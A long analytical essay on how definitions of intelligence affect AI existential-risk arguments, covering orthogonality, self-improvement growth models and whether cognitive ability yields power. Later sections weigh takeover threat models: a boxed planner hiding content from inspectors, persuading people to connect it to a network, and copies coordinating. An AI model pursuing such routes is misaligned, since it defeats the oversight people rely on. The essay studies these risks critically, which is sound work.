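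They then try each sense in both premises. If intelligence means general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis says that a machine could far exceed people in virtually every domain and still care only about paperclips. But people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it was a waste of time and stop. A defender of the thesis has four ways to explain why a machine with even more general intelligence would carry on counting.

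- The machine is unable to reflect on its goals.
- It is able to, but wouldn't.
- It would reflect on them, but never revise them.
- It would revise them, but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so each option needs a substantial new argument.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, the claim that humans would lose control becomes doubtful. An ordinary chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. In a scenario from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, however, a computer whose goal is to play the best possible chess works out that it needs electricity, more computing power and its own survival. Müller and Cannon say this computer has stepped outside the "frame" of chess, which they regard as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot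 soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a Go machine can widen its frame enough to think of robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, they ask, why couldn't it also realise that some things matter more than Go?

They conclude that no notion of intelligence is both general enough for AI to threaten humanity and instrumental enough to exclude ethical reflection. They still think instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and add that they could be wrong about the standard argument.

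### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He treats intelligence as having many dimensions and counts a mind as more intelligent than before when it dominates its earlier self, so his argument doesn't need a single scale.

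Häggström argues that the first of the four options contradicts the definition of superintelligence, because a machine that far exceeds us in virtually every domain must be able to think about ethics. He argues that the fourth makes no sense for an AI, whose goals are by definition whatever it acts towards. On the second, he says a superintelligent machine would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals, the ones it pursues as steps towards something else. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, and suspects that this may depend on its design.

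Suppose a paperclip-making machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The only standard it has at that point for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

Häggström allows for exceptions. In one of them, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker, reads its code and orders it to make preserving ecosystems its goal. The captor threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find if it refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that it would give in under the two classical theories of rational decision, but apparently not under a newer one designed partly to resist blackmail.

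The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

Müller and Cannon listed thoughts that the standard argument allows a superintelligent Go machine to have, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and thoughts it apparently can't have, such as that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström separates being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. He holds that the machine can consider anything we can, but that greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

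He then in effect applies the substitution test to the word "utility". If negative utility means fewer wins at Go, killing everyone without affecting the number of wins has zero utility, so the claim is false and the machine rejects it. If negative utility means less pleasure and more suffering, the machine can agree that the claim is true and still not care.

Häggström accepts that his reasoning would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true in a strong enough form.

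- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them (moral cognitivism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (moral internalism).

He is sceptical, but concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, and the three claims together would rule out most such goals. He concludes that the claims lower the risk without removing it. If someone gives each claim an even chance and treats them as independent, the probability that all three hold is one in eight, so a risk that would otherwise be 8% falls to 7%.

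Even that reduction depends on the true morality protecting us. Häggström points to a passage where Bostrom considers what would follow if only pleasure mattered. A machine acting on that morality would have reason to turn all the matter it could, including our brains, into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently.

### Whether reflection changes goals

When Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers online, one reader asked them to imagine a person who is certain that he is in a simulation and that everyone else, including his children, is in a secret prison. They will all go free if white wins a certain game of Go in the simulation, but will be tortured for ever if black wins. This person would happily bribe or hurt the simulated player of black, and wouldn't care that winning by superior play was more honourable. He would have most of the thoughts on the first list and dismiss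 most of those on the second, although he can reflect as well as anyone.

The example shows that ruthlessness about a game needn't come from an inability to reflect. But this man cares about Go only because he loves his children, so the example doesn't show that a reflective mind could care about Go for its own sake.

Another reader, who believes in objective moral truths, granted that a machine could learn that making paperclips was wrong, but asked how this would change its behaviour. The paper's defence was that, under Müller and Cannon's interpretation of the orthogonality thesis, an agent can't even consider such matters. Somebody answered that the thesis is about what agents pursue, not what they can consider. That seems right, because Müller and Cannon take the thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but Bostrom's wording is only about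 which final goals a mind could have.

A less successful objection was that a version of AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward, would be superintelligent and would never abandon its goal. But another reader noted that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it isn't evidence of what a mind that could reason about them would do.

Human beings are better evidence. One reader pointed out that people with general intelligence have stuck for years to goals as different as proving Fermat's Last Theorem and reaching nirvana. Müller and Cannon suggested that reflecting on goals wouldn't produce random results. But the results could be predictable and still bad for us. Two nationalists from rival countries might become cleverer and more thoughtful without changing sides, because their loyalties came from where they grew up, not from a mistake in reasoning.

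So a mind that can reflect on its goals won't necessarily change them. To revise a goal, it needs a standard for judging the new goal better, and skill at planning, learning or remembering doesn't supply one. People often revise a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about, as when a lawyer gives up a partnership to see more of her family. A machine with several conflicting aims might do the same, and we can infer little about it from Häggström's argument, which concerns a machine with only one aim. But the machine might still not end up with aims we would welcome.

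If intelligence is a cluster of abilities, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that a machine could far exceed people on every ability in the cluster, including answering questions about ethics, and have more or less any final goal. That is plausible unless Häggström's three claims hold. A critic could add "adopting worthwhile goals" to the cluster, which would make the thesis false by definition. But then the prediction that people will build a superintelligence becomes much bolder, because the machine would have to surpass us at everything else and also have worthwhile goals. A machine that had every ability except the new one wouldn't count as a superintelligence but could be just as dangerous.

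The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. The claim that a superintelligence is *likely* to have harmful goals needs evidence about how people build and train machines.

### Fodor's three conceptions

Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, brings a wider charge against Bostrom's 2014 book. He finds three conceptions of intelligence in it.

1. The ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform.
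2. A measurable quantity on a single dimension, representing how effective a mind is in general.
3. Skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

For each conception, he then judges the likelihood of four outcomes that he thinks Bostrom's argument depends on. The "superpowers" are six skills that Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence.

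| Outcome | 1. Human tasks | 2. Single quantity | 3. Planning and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast growth in intelligence | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals, such as making paperclips | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| No change to its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four outcomes likely, so Fodor concludes that Bostrom needs to switch between conceptions. He admits that his entries are vague and subjective, and some are open to challenge. He bases the lower two entries in the first column on the idea that a machine able to ponder moral dilemmas and write poetry would use those abilities to find reasons against filling the universe with paperclips. If being able to reflect on goals doesn't imply changing them, "unclear" would be a fairer entry for both.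 The first conception would then clearly fail on only one outcome, very fast growth.

Fodor's case on growth starts from an equation in Bostrom's book. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, explains it, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$I$ is the system's intelligence, $t$ is time, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. $O$ is the effort that goes into improving the system. Bostrom calls this "optimization power", but it does not mean the power to bring about preferred outcomes here, so "design effort" is a clearer name.

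Suppose the machine does its own design work, with effort proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its current level. If the constant of proportionality is 0.2 a year, for example, intelligence doubles about every three and a half years.

Fodor objects that this equation needs the second conception, because $I$ has to be a single quantity. But Bostrom expects a superintelligence to design better machines because designing machines is one of the things people can do, and that reasoning uses the first conception. Fodor argues that if intelligence is a wide range of separate abilities, there is no single variable to put into the equation. A single quantity like IQ would fit the equation, but a machine with a very high score might still be useless at designing AI.

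### Growth with several abilities

A reader of Fodor's post replied that several abilities could reinforce one another, as they arguably did in human evolution, and so undergo runaway growth together. Fodor accepted that this was possible, but said that Bostrom hadn't argued for it, and that with dozens of abilities, some could just as easily slow the growth of others.

We can use a simple model to see what the reply requires. Let $x$ be a machine's skill at writing software and $y$ its skill at designing experiments. The machine learns from better experiments how to improve its software, and better software helps it design experiments.

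$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,y \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = b\,x$$

Here $a$ is how much each point of experimental skill adds to software skill per year, and $b$ is how much each point of software skill adds to experimental skill. To find the growth rate, we differentiate the first equation and substitute the second into it:

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = a\,\frac{dy}{dt} = ab\,x$$

A quantity that grows exponentially at rate $k$ has a second derivative of $k^2$ times itself, so $k = \sqrt{ab}$. If $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.1, then $ab$ is 0.04 and both abilities end up growing at a rate of 0.2 a year, the same rate as in the example with a single quantity, although nothing in this model is called intelligence.

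If $b$ is zero, software skill no longer helps with experiments. Experimental skill stays where it started, and software skill rises by the same amount every year. The table compares the two cases for a machine that starts at 1 on both abilities.

| Years | Software, $b$ = 0.1 | Experiments, $b$ = 0.1 | Software, $b$ = 0 | Experiments, $b$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.6 | 5 | 1 |
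| 20 | 82 | 41 | 9 | 1 |
| 30 | 605 | 303 | 13 | 1 |

Exponential growth in this model depends on a closed loop, in which each ability improves the other. It doesn't require a single scale of intelligence or an exchange rate between the abilities. If we measure software skill in units half as large, every score for it doubles. The value of $a$ then rises to 0.8 and $b$ falls to 0.05, but their product is still 0.04 and the growth rate is still 0.2. This makes growth easier to discuss than overall rankings, which can reverse when we change the units of one ability.

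The reader who suggested the reply said that growth would run away as long as all the eigenvalues were positive. The eigenvalues are the growth rates that the pair of equations allows, here 0.2 and −0.2. This condition is stricter than necessary, because one positive rate is enough. The part that shrinks soon becomes negligible.

With three abilities in a ring, each improving the next, the growth rate is the cube root of the product of the three coefficients. If any coefficient is zero, the loop is broken and growth is no longer exponential. A machine could therefore be superb at most parts of AI research and still not improve exponentially because it couldn't do one essential part, unless people did that part for it. An ability that directly improves itself forms a loop on its own.

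A negative $b$ represents Fodor's worry that abilities may hold one another back. If $b$ is −0.1, work on software makes experimental skill decline to zero in about five and a half years. By then software skill has reached only 2.2, and it stops rising. So his objection succeeds against anyone who merely assumes that abilities help one another.

Another reader argued that a machine better than us at every cognitive task would also be better at improving any ability, including the ability to make improvements. Fodor answered that the ability to improve a skill may have little to do with the skill itself. Designing a better chess program, for example, may not depend on playing chess well. That is a good reason to ask which abilities help to improve others, but a loop of self-improvement only has to include the abilities that machine designers use.

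### How fast the loop runs

A closed loop can still be slow. If we cut $b$ from 0.1 to 0.001, the growth rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02 a year, and the abilities take about 35 years to double instead of three and a half. Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* gives reasons to expect weak links of this kind. Getting many specialised subsystems to work together takes trial and error, and experiments on chemical, biological or social systems take time however fast the computer is. These objections are stronger against growth within days than against growth over decades.

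In another of Bostrom's arguments, an AI has two subsystems, and one improves quickly but contributes nothing until it passes some threshold. The whole system could then suddenly get much better. Fodor objects that this assumes the rapid progress it is supposed to explain. The two-ability model is open to a similar complaint if someone picks large values of $a$ and $b$ without evidence. The model shows how separate abilities could grow together, but those values have to come from observation.

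The model also assumes that improvements don't get harder to find. If doubling an ability instead halves how much it gains from the same amount of help, then in the long run both abilities grow by a roughly constant amount each year, even though the loop is closed.

Whether growth looks explosive can also depend on how we measure it. According to a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computing power and algorithmic performance behind chess programs grew exponentially over more than 30 years, but the programs' Elo ratings rose in nearly a straight line. A player 100 Elo points ahead should win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1 if we ignore draws. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a straight line in Elo points is an exponential curve in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

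Chalmers notes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements reasonably well. It is safer to predict something we can observe directly, such as how long a machine will take to halve the cost of training its successor, because rescaling the measure of intelligence doesn't change that time.

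### Hanson's betterness explosion

The economist Robin Hanson attacked vague definitions with a parody, *The Betterness Explosion* (Hanson, 2011). In it, someone discovers a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory. He soon has better hair, jokes and business, then a better army. Hanson mockingly concludes that it seems very important for the first person who discovers the theory to be nice.

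Hanson thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. On his view, an intelligent thing has many useful capabilities rather than one special capability called intelligence. Making it smarter therefore means improving a wide range of capabilities, and there is usually no quick way to do that. He allows that a drugged person may suddenly get better at many things when the drug wears off, but that only removes a handicap. He doesn't rule out an explosion, but he wants clearer signs that a powerful general theory of intelligence exists before he takes the fear seriously.

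The parody tests the claim that "a more intelligent machine will be better at making itself more intelligent" by replacing "more intelligent" with "better". The original sounds almost obvious, but "a better machine will be better at making itself better" plainly leaves out which abilities improve which others. This is a strong objection to anyone who relies on the word "intelligent" instead of describing the loop of self-improvement.

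Hanson's objection is weaker against someone who can describe a set of abilities that improve one another, because a machine needs only that, not a theory of everything good. Broad improvement also doesn't always require a grand theory. Language models trained with more computation tend to do better on many different benchmarks at once, which is at least a partial exception to Hanson's claim that broad improvements are hard to come by. But that method requires money and chips, so it doesn't show that one machine could improve itself in a few days.

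Hanson describes a closed loop of his own in *Value Explosions Are Rare*. Improving all the little things in the world usually makes it easier for the world as a whole to improve them further, and he thinks this effect has been remarkably robust for humans. On this view, the loop runs through farms, factories, schools and laboratories, and no single part contains all of it. His disagreement with those who expect one machine to race ahead is about how much of the loop that machine could contain. In a later passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson defines "smarter" as being better able to do a wide range of mental tasks with fixed resources. Under that definition, for one machine to race ahead, a small team's AI would have to outdo the rest of the world economy at innovation, stealing resources, or some mixture of the two.

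### Chalmers's argument without "intelligence"

Hanson asks for a reason to think that many abilities would rise together. A year earlier, Chalmers had written a version of the argument that states that claim as a premise and doesn't use the word "intelligence". His version needs three things.

- A self-amplifying capacity, which he calls *G*. Increases in *G* go with at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have *G*.
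- The ability of people to create a system with more *G* than they have themselves.
- Another capacity that we care about, *H*, which is correlated with *G*, so that a large enough increase in *G* always brings some increase in *H*.

He suggests programming ability as an example of *G* and some specific reasoning ability as *H*. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, that machine can build a still better one, and reasoning ability rises with each generation.

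In the formal version, suppose the first machine has 1.1 times as much *G* as its makers. Because *G* is self-amplifying, each machine can create another with at least 1.1 times as much *G* as itself. After $n$ generations, *G* has grown by a factor of at least $1.1^n$, so a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations. If a hundredfold increase in *H* requires a thousandfold increase in *G*, it takes at most 73 generations. This holds only if nothing, such as a war or a decision not to continue, stops the machines from using their capacities.

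The argument uses multiples of *G*, so it needs a scale for *G* with a true zero. The link between *G* and *H* can be much looser. Chalmers also mentions a version in which *G* and *H* are jointly self-amplifying, so that high values of both lead to higher values of each, as in the closed loop of the two-ability model.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the improvements never stop, but together they add only about 21%. He expects better returns than that, partly because small differences in human design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Thorstad objects that the growth assumptions behind Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments lack adequate support. Replacing "intelligence" with *G* doesn't answer this objection, but it makes clear that answering it would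 take measurements of how much each gain in programming ability adds to the ability to build better programmers.

The correlation between *G* and *H* also needs its own evidence. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that an explosion in design ability would bring an explosion in the capacity to do science than in the capacity to be happy. He adds that the correlation need only hold within one type of machine that we could build.

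His version shows that an argument for an explosion doesn't need a definition of intelligence, as long as it names the capacities involved. Naming them also prevents the common shortcut of going from an explosion in a machine's "intelligence" to an explosion in its powers of persuasion. Someone who has shown only that its programming ability will explode still has to explain what programming has to do with persuasion.

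## From cognitive ability to power over events

A machine could be far better than people at planning, learning, communication and memory and still own nothing, know nobody and have no right to sign a contract. The third step of the risk argument is the claim that such a machine would gain power over events anyway. The definition of intelligence determines how much evidence that claim needs.

### Where the doubtful claim ends up

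If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a superintelligence achieves its goals by definition, even when people try to stop it, but a machine that excels at cognitive tasks might not be intelligent in this sense. Defining intelligence as a cluster of abilities lets us test whether a machine is a superintelligence, but whether it would achieve its goals is then a separate empirical question.

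Changing the definition of intelligence moves the doubt to a different step of the argument without reducing it. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that people will build a machine that far exceeds them on every ability in the cluster, a 25% chance that such a machine could then get its way against them, and no chance that any other kind of machine could. The chance that people will build a machine that could get its way against them is then 20%, whichever definition you use.

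| | Ability cluster | Achieving goals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people build a superintelligence | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a superintelligence could get its way | 25% | 100% |
| Overall chance | 20% | 20% |

Someone who takes the 80% from one column and the 100% from the other gets an overall chance of 80%, which is four times too high.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes power part of its definition of AGI, which is "by our stipulation" powerful enough to dominate humanity. It presents a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might take over, while an aligned one would give the people who controlled it more power than anyone can be trusted with. That is a fair way to argue, but a forecast that machines will soon match a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities isn't a forecast of AGI as the paper defines it.

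*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the suggestion that people could restrain a superintelligence by withholding resources or weapons, or by switching it off. It replies that this underestimates what a superintelligence can do, since it could manipulate economic systems, hack its way to weapons and prepare for a shutdown. The reply may be right, but if "superintelligence" means superhuman cognitive performance, defending it requires evidence about banks, weapons security and power grids as well as about minds.

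### Vinding's two senses

Magnus Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, distinguishes cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals. He was answering the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. He says a competent head on a body without arms or legs could only wish regretfully for tools. People also have hands with fine control, vocal cords, an upright walk and brains that can acquire culture, so over many generations they built things that let them avoid lions altogether. In his view, the brain is necessary for what we achieve but rarely sufficient.

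Many achievements also take more than one agent. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who thinks greater-than-human intelligences already exist. Naam's example is Intel, where large teams use computers to design each new processor. Vinding adds that even a company like Intel depends entirely on the rest of the world economy.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes the same point with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob is an average twenty-first-century American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from other people's discoveries, and from banks and communications that let strangers work together. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician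 John von Neumann among them. We shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to match what a hundred thousand people can do.

These examples are strong evidence against the idea that individual brains explain human power. They are weaker evidence about machines, because a machine might be able to use everything that Bob has. AI Impacts itself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating.

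One participant in the conversation that Vinding was answering drew the opposite lesson from his emphasis on tools. They argued that if tools multiply the advantage of being cleverer than the competition, a quick takeover becomes more likely as technology advances. Vinding replied that everyone else would have better tools too, that the machine would have more technology to master, and that people would know more about the dangers. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether new tools help attackers more than defenders. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which surveys expectations about advanced AI, lists technology that favours attack as a critical factor in the case for extinction. A definition of intelligence cannot settle whether technology favours attack, because that depends on weapons and computer security.

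### Which sense Yudkowsky uses

Readers of Yudkowsky disagree about which of these senses he means. One pointed out that he defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, which is about achieving goals. Another replied that he worries about a superintelligent program with only a little influence on the world, which would make no sense if intelligence were the ability to achieve goals. In some of his scenarios, a machine starts with little more than its cognitive abilities and manipulates somebody into building a factory for it. The second reader suggested that Yudkowsky measures intelligence by the achievement of goals, but is so confident that cognitive ability leads to it that he often sees no need to distinguish the two.

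"Nonsense" is too strong, because Legg and Hutter's formula combines an agent's success across a vast range of environments, and a machine can score very high while stuck in one where it can do almost nothing. A high overall score doesn't guarantee success in the machine's actual environment, so anyone who defends Yudkowsky's usage this way has to give up the claim that a superintelligence by definition achieves its goals.

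John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a definition between the two senses. Matuschak records in *Rich Sutton* that McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition includes the commander's planning but not his army. It doesn't settle how much of anyone's success comes from the computational part, which is what Vinding and Yudkowsky disagree about.

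### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

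He considered switching to a definition based on handling abstract concepts, but the most powerful people aren't the best at that. He suspects that extreme power is even less closely related to this kind of intelligence than to height. In his view, games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning, while power in the real world comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

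Patel also credits the economist Garett Jones with the finding that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, whereas a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers, arguing that people in smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can organise complicated projects such as making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

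The contrast between individuals and countries could arise without any spillovers. Suppose each person's income depends a little on IQ and a great deal on luck. The luck makes the correlation between individuals weak, but it mostly cancels out when we average over millions of people, so the correlation between countries would be strong. It would be better evidence of spillovers if one extra IQ point went with a larger rise in income between countries than between people in the same country. Even then, we would have to rule out that richer countries score higher because they have better schools and healthier children.

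The evidence about individuals has a different limitation, which is that it covers only fairly small differences in ability. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far too little to buy control of a government. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average. If ability and power had a correlation of 0.3, we would expect someone at that level to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in power. But if the same linear relationship held for a machine 20 standard deviations above average in ability, it would be 6 above average in power, a level that about one person in a billion reaches on a bell curve. Nobody knows whether the relationship continues that far, so evidence about people can't establish whether a much greater gap in ability would bring a little power or a lot.

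Powerful people also have to want power. *disentangling competence and intelligence* gives the example of weakness of will, which can stop a highly intelligent person from doing what would achieve their goals. Part of the reason physicists don't run the world may be that few of them have tried. Someone replying to Patel listed charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk as other things that matter, but asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can be important for gaining power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent.

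### Copies, coordination and trust

Patel grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. A reply to Patel's essay described an AI that combined a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social intuition, and ran as thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing the same goals. Another reader argued that one AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and transfer memories between copies. On this view, Patel is right that groups have more power than individuals, but this isn't reassuring about AI.

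The size of such a group would depend on the available computing power. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person and working all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. Together they would do as much thinking as 42,000 full-time workers. The Manhattan Project's workforce was of the same order of magnitude, but much of its work was building and running plants, which the copies couldn't do by thinking. Copies of one program may also share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them could all miss the same mistake.

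Trust is another obstacle. AI Impacts argues that AI systems are at a disadvantage as employees because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. An employer might therefore prefer a less capable combination of people and simpler software. But an AI could talk to every voter individually, which no human candidate can do, and people may come to trust a system that has given them good advice for years.

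People can also give a machine authority without trusting it much. A company that has to answer a million customers a day may let an AI approve refunds because its competitors do, and later let it approve contracts. So Patel's account of where power comes from seems right, but it leaves open whether machines will get that power.

### Better minds or better equipment

Some critics argue that the advantages usually predicted for a superintelligence, such as faster processing, larger memories and instant sharing of knowledge between copies, would let a machine do more of the same kind of thinking without making it a better mind. They conclude that people should worry about ordinary faults acting at enormous speed and scale. Their example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which needed no superhuman thoughts to kill crew members, only incompatible orders and control of life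 support.

To test whether the distinction changes the risk, we can imagine two machines that have the same abilities for different reasons. One finds weaknesses in a bank's software by checking a million possibilities an hour, and the other by understanding software in an unfamiliar way. If both find the same weaknesses in the same time, they put the bank in equal danger.

The distinction between faster and better thinking matters when a task involves waiting for results from the outside world. Suppose a research project takes an ordinary mind 12 months of thinking and 12 months of experiments. One machine thinks a thousand times as fast, while another thinks at human speed but chooses its experiments so well that it needs only a tenth as many.

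| | Thinking (months) | Experiments (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mind | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Faster mind | 0.01 | 12 | 12 |
| Mind that chooses better experiments | 12 | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| Mind with both advantages | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Giving a mind a faster machine can at most halve the total, but better judgement could remove that limit.

The critics also conclude that human experts could understand anything such a machine produced, given enough time. Even if that is true, an explanation that takes ten years to follow won't help someone who has an hour to decide whether to approve the machine's plan. The critics' point that people can limit equipment is more useful in practice. A developer can run fewer copies of a machine or take away its control of life support, even if nobody knows how to make its judgement worse in only the dangerous respects.

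### A planner with no access

Suppose a machine plans better than any person but has no money, tools or accounts. It runs on a computer without a network connection and can only put text on a screen.

If we define intelligence as achieving goals and judge the machine in its actual position, it isn't very intelligent, since a toddler who can open a door gets more done. The claim that a superintelligence would get its way is still true, but it doesn't apply to this machine. If an engineer then gives the machine an email account, its intelligence may rise enormously even though nothing in the program has changed.

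If we define intelligence as a cluster of abilities, the machine is a superhuman planner both before and after it gets the account, so we still have to work out what it could do in each case. Before it has the account, somebody must read its plans and act on them. A manager who builds a factory from one of its plans gives it influence, but only over a factory that the manager wanted anyway. To serve a goal of its own, the machine would have to hide something in the plan that an inspection would miss, or persuade somebody to connect it to a network.

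According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, some people who expect a superintelligence to escape human control think it could gain vast power merely by sending emails or tweets, because it would know exactly what words would make people do what it wants. This assumes great skill at persuasion, which a machine has not demonstrated if it has only shown that it can plan. The machine would also need a way to hold money, and it would have to wait for people to answer its messages.

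Suppose a machine's plan to gain power has four necessary steps (getting connected, persuading an accomplice, obtaining money and avoiding discovery), and each has a 70% chance of success if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan then has about a 24% chance of success. A good planner may find other routes. If the machine can try five independent plans with the same odds, the chance that at least one works is about 75%. But if people switch it off after the first failure, it can't try the rest. Superhuman planning makes the machine more likely to find good routes, but the number of attempts it gets depends on the people around it.

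### Premises the argument has to state

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses speakers' arguments about AI risk, found that four speakers used the same chain of reasoning. It goes from AI surpassing human intelligence, to AI being able to model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, to humans being unable to control it. If "intelligence" means a cluster of abilities, this chain needs several further premises.

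- *Access.* The machine has, or can get, some means of affecting the world, such as a network connection, money, equipment or people who act on its advice. AI Impacts points out that an AI's wages would probably go to its owners.
- *Speed.* It can act before people notice and respond. Fast thinking isn't enough if each step has to wait for a delivery, an experiment or a reply.
- *Number of copies.* Enough copies can run at once, and enough of them work towards the machine's own goals instead of the tasks people give them. AI Impacts thinks that a total only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, whereas one as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.
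- *Human cooperation.* Enough people help, whether because the machine has deceived or paid them, or because they want what it offers. Otherwise it needs robots or other tools that can replace them.
- *Room for improvement.* The relevant tasks allow performance far above the human level. A machine may not be able to forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, for example.
- *Opposition.* The machine has an advantage over people who use the best available software, including other AI systems, and not just over people working unaided.

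The argument also has to show that the machine would try to gain this much power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines mathematical results by Turner and colleagues that are supposed to show that agents tend to keep their options open. It objects that keeping options open falls far short of gathering enough resources to disempower humanity. It also separates the claim that a machine would pursue its goals in such a catastrophic way from the claim that it would succeed.

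These premises needn't be independent. Money can buy computing power for more copies, and one cooperative employee can supply access. Anyone who rejects the argument because a machine would lack one of these things should therefore check whether it could use another to get it.

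## Setting thresholds for general intelligence and superintelligence

Companies, journalists and lawmakers often ask whether a machine is an AGI or a superintelligence, rather than where it ranks. A yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. Anyone who sets one has to choose which abilities count, at how many of them the machine must succeed, whom it has to beat, by what margin, and with what tools and time.

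### How each choice changes the verdict

This table gives the percentage of tasks completed by a hypothetical machine, the median adult and the best expert. For each ability, the median adult is the person who ranks in the middle, and the best expert is the person who ranks highest.

| | Planning | Learning | Communication | Memory | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, one hour, no notes | 70 | 62 | 75 | 35 | 40 |
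| Median adult, one hour, no notes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Best expert, one hour, no notes | 90 | 85 | 88 | 80 | 92 |
| Machine, one week with notes | 72 | 64 | 76 | 92 | 41 |
| Median adult, one week with notes | 75 | 70 | 60 | 90 | 65 |

Suppose the machine has to beat the median adult, by any margin, on at least three of four abilities: planning, learning, communication and memory. Everyone gets an hour per task and no notes. The machine passes, because it falls short only on memory. Each later row below changes only one of these five choices.

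| Choice changed | New requirement | Abilities passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Planning, learning, communication | Pass |
| Which abilities | Persuasion replaces communication | Planning, learning | Fail |
| How many | All four | Planning, learning, communication | Fail |
| Compared with whom | The best expert | None | Fail |
| Margin | A lead of at least 15 points | Planning, communication | Fail |
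| Tools and time | A week and notes for everyone | Communication, memory | Fail |

The machine would beat the median adult on all four abilities if it alone got the week and the notes. A company could easily make this unfair comparison by accident if it tested its product with all the usual tools and took the human scores from an old study.

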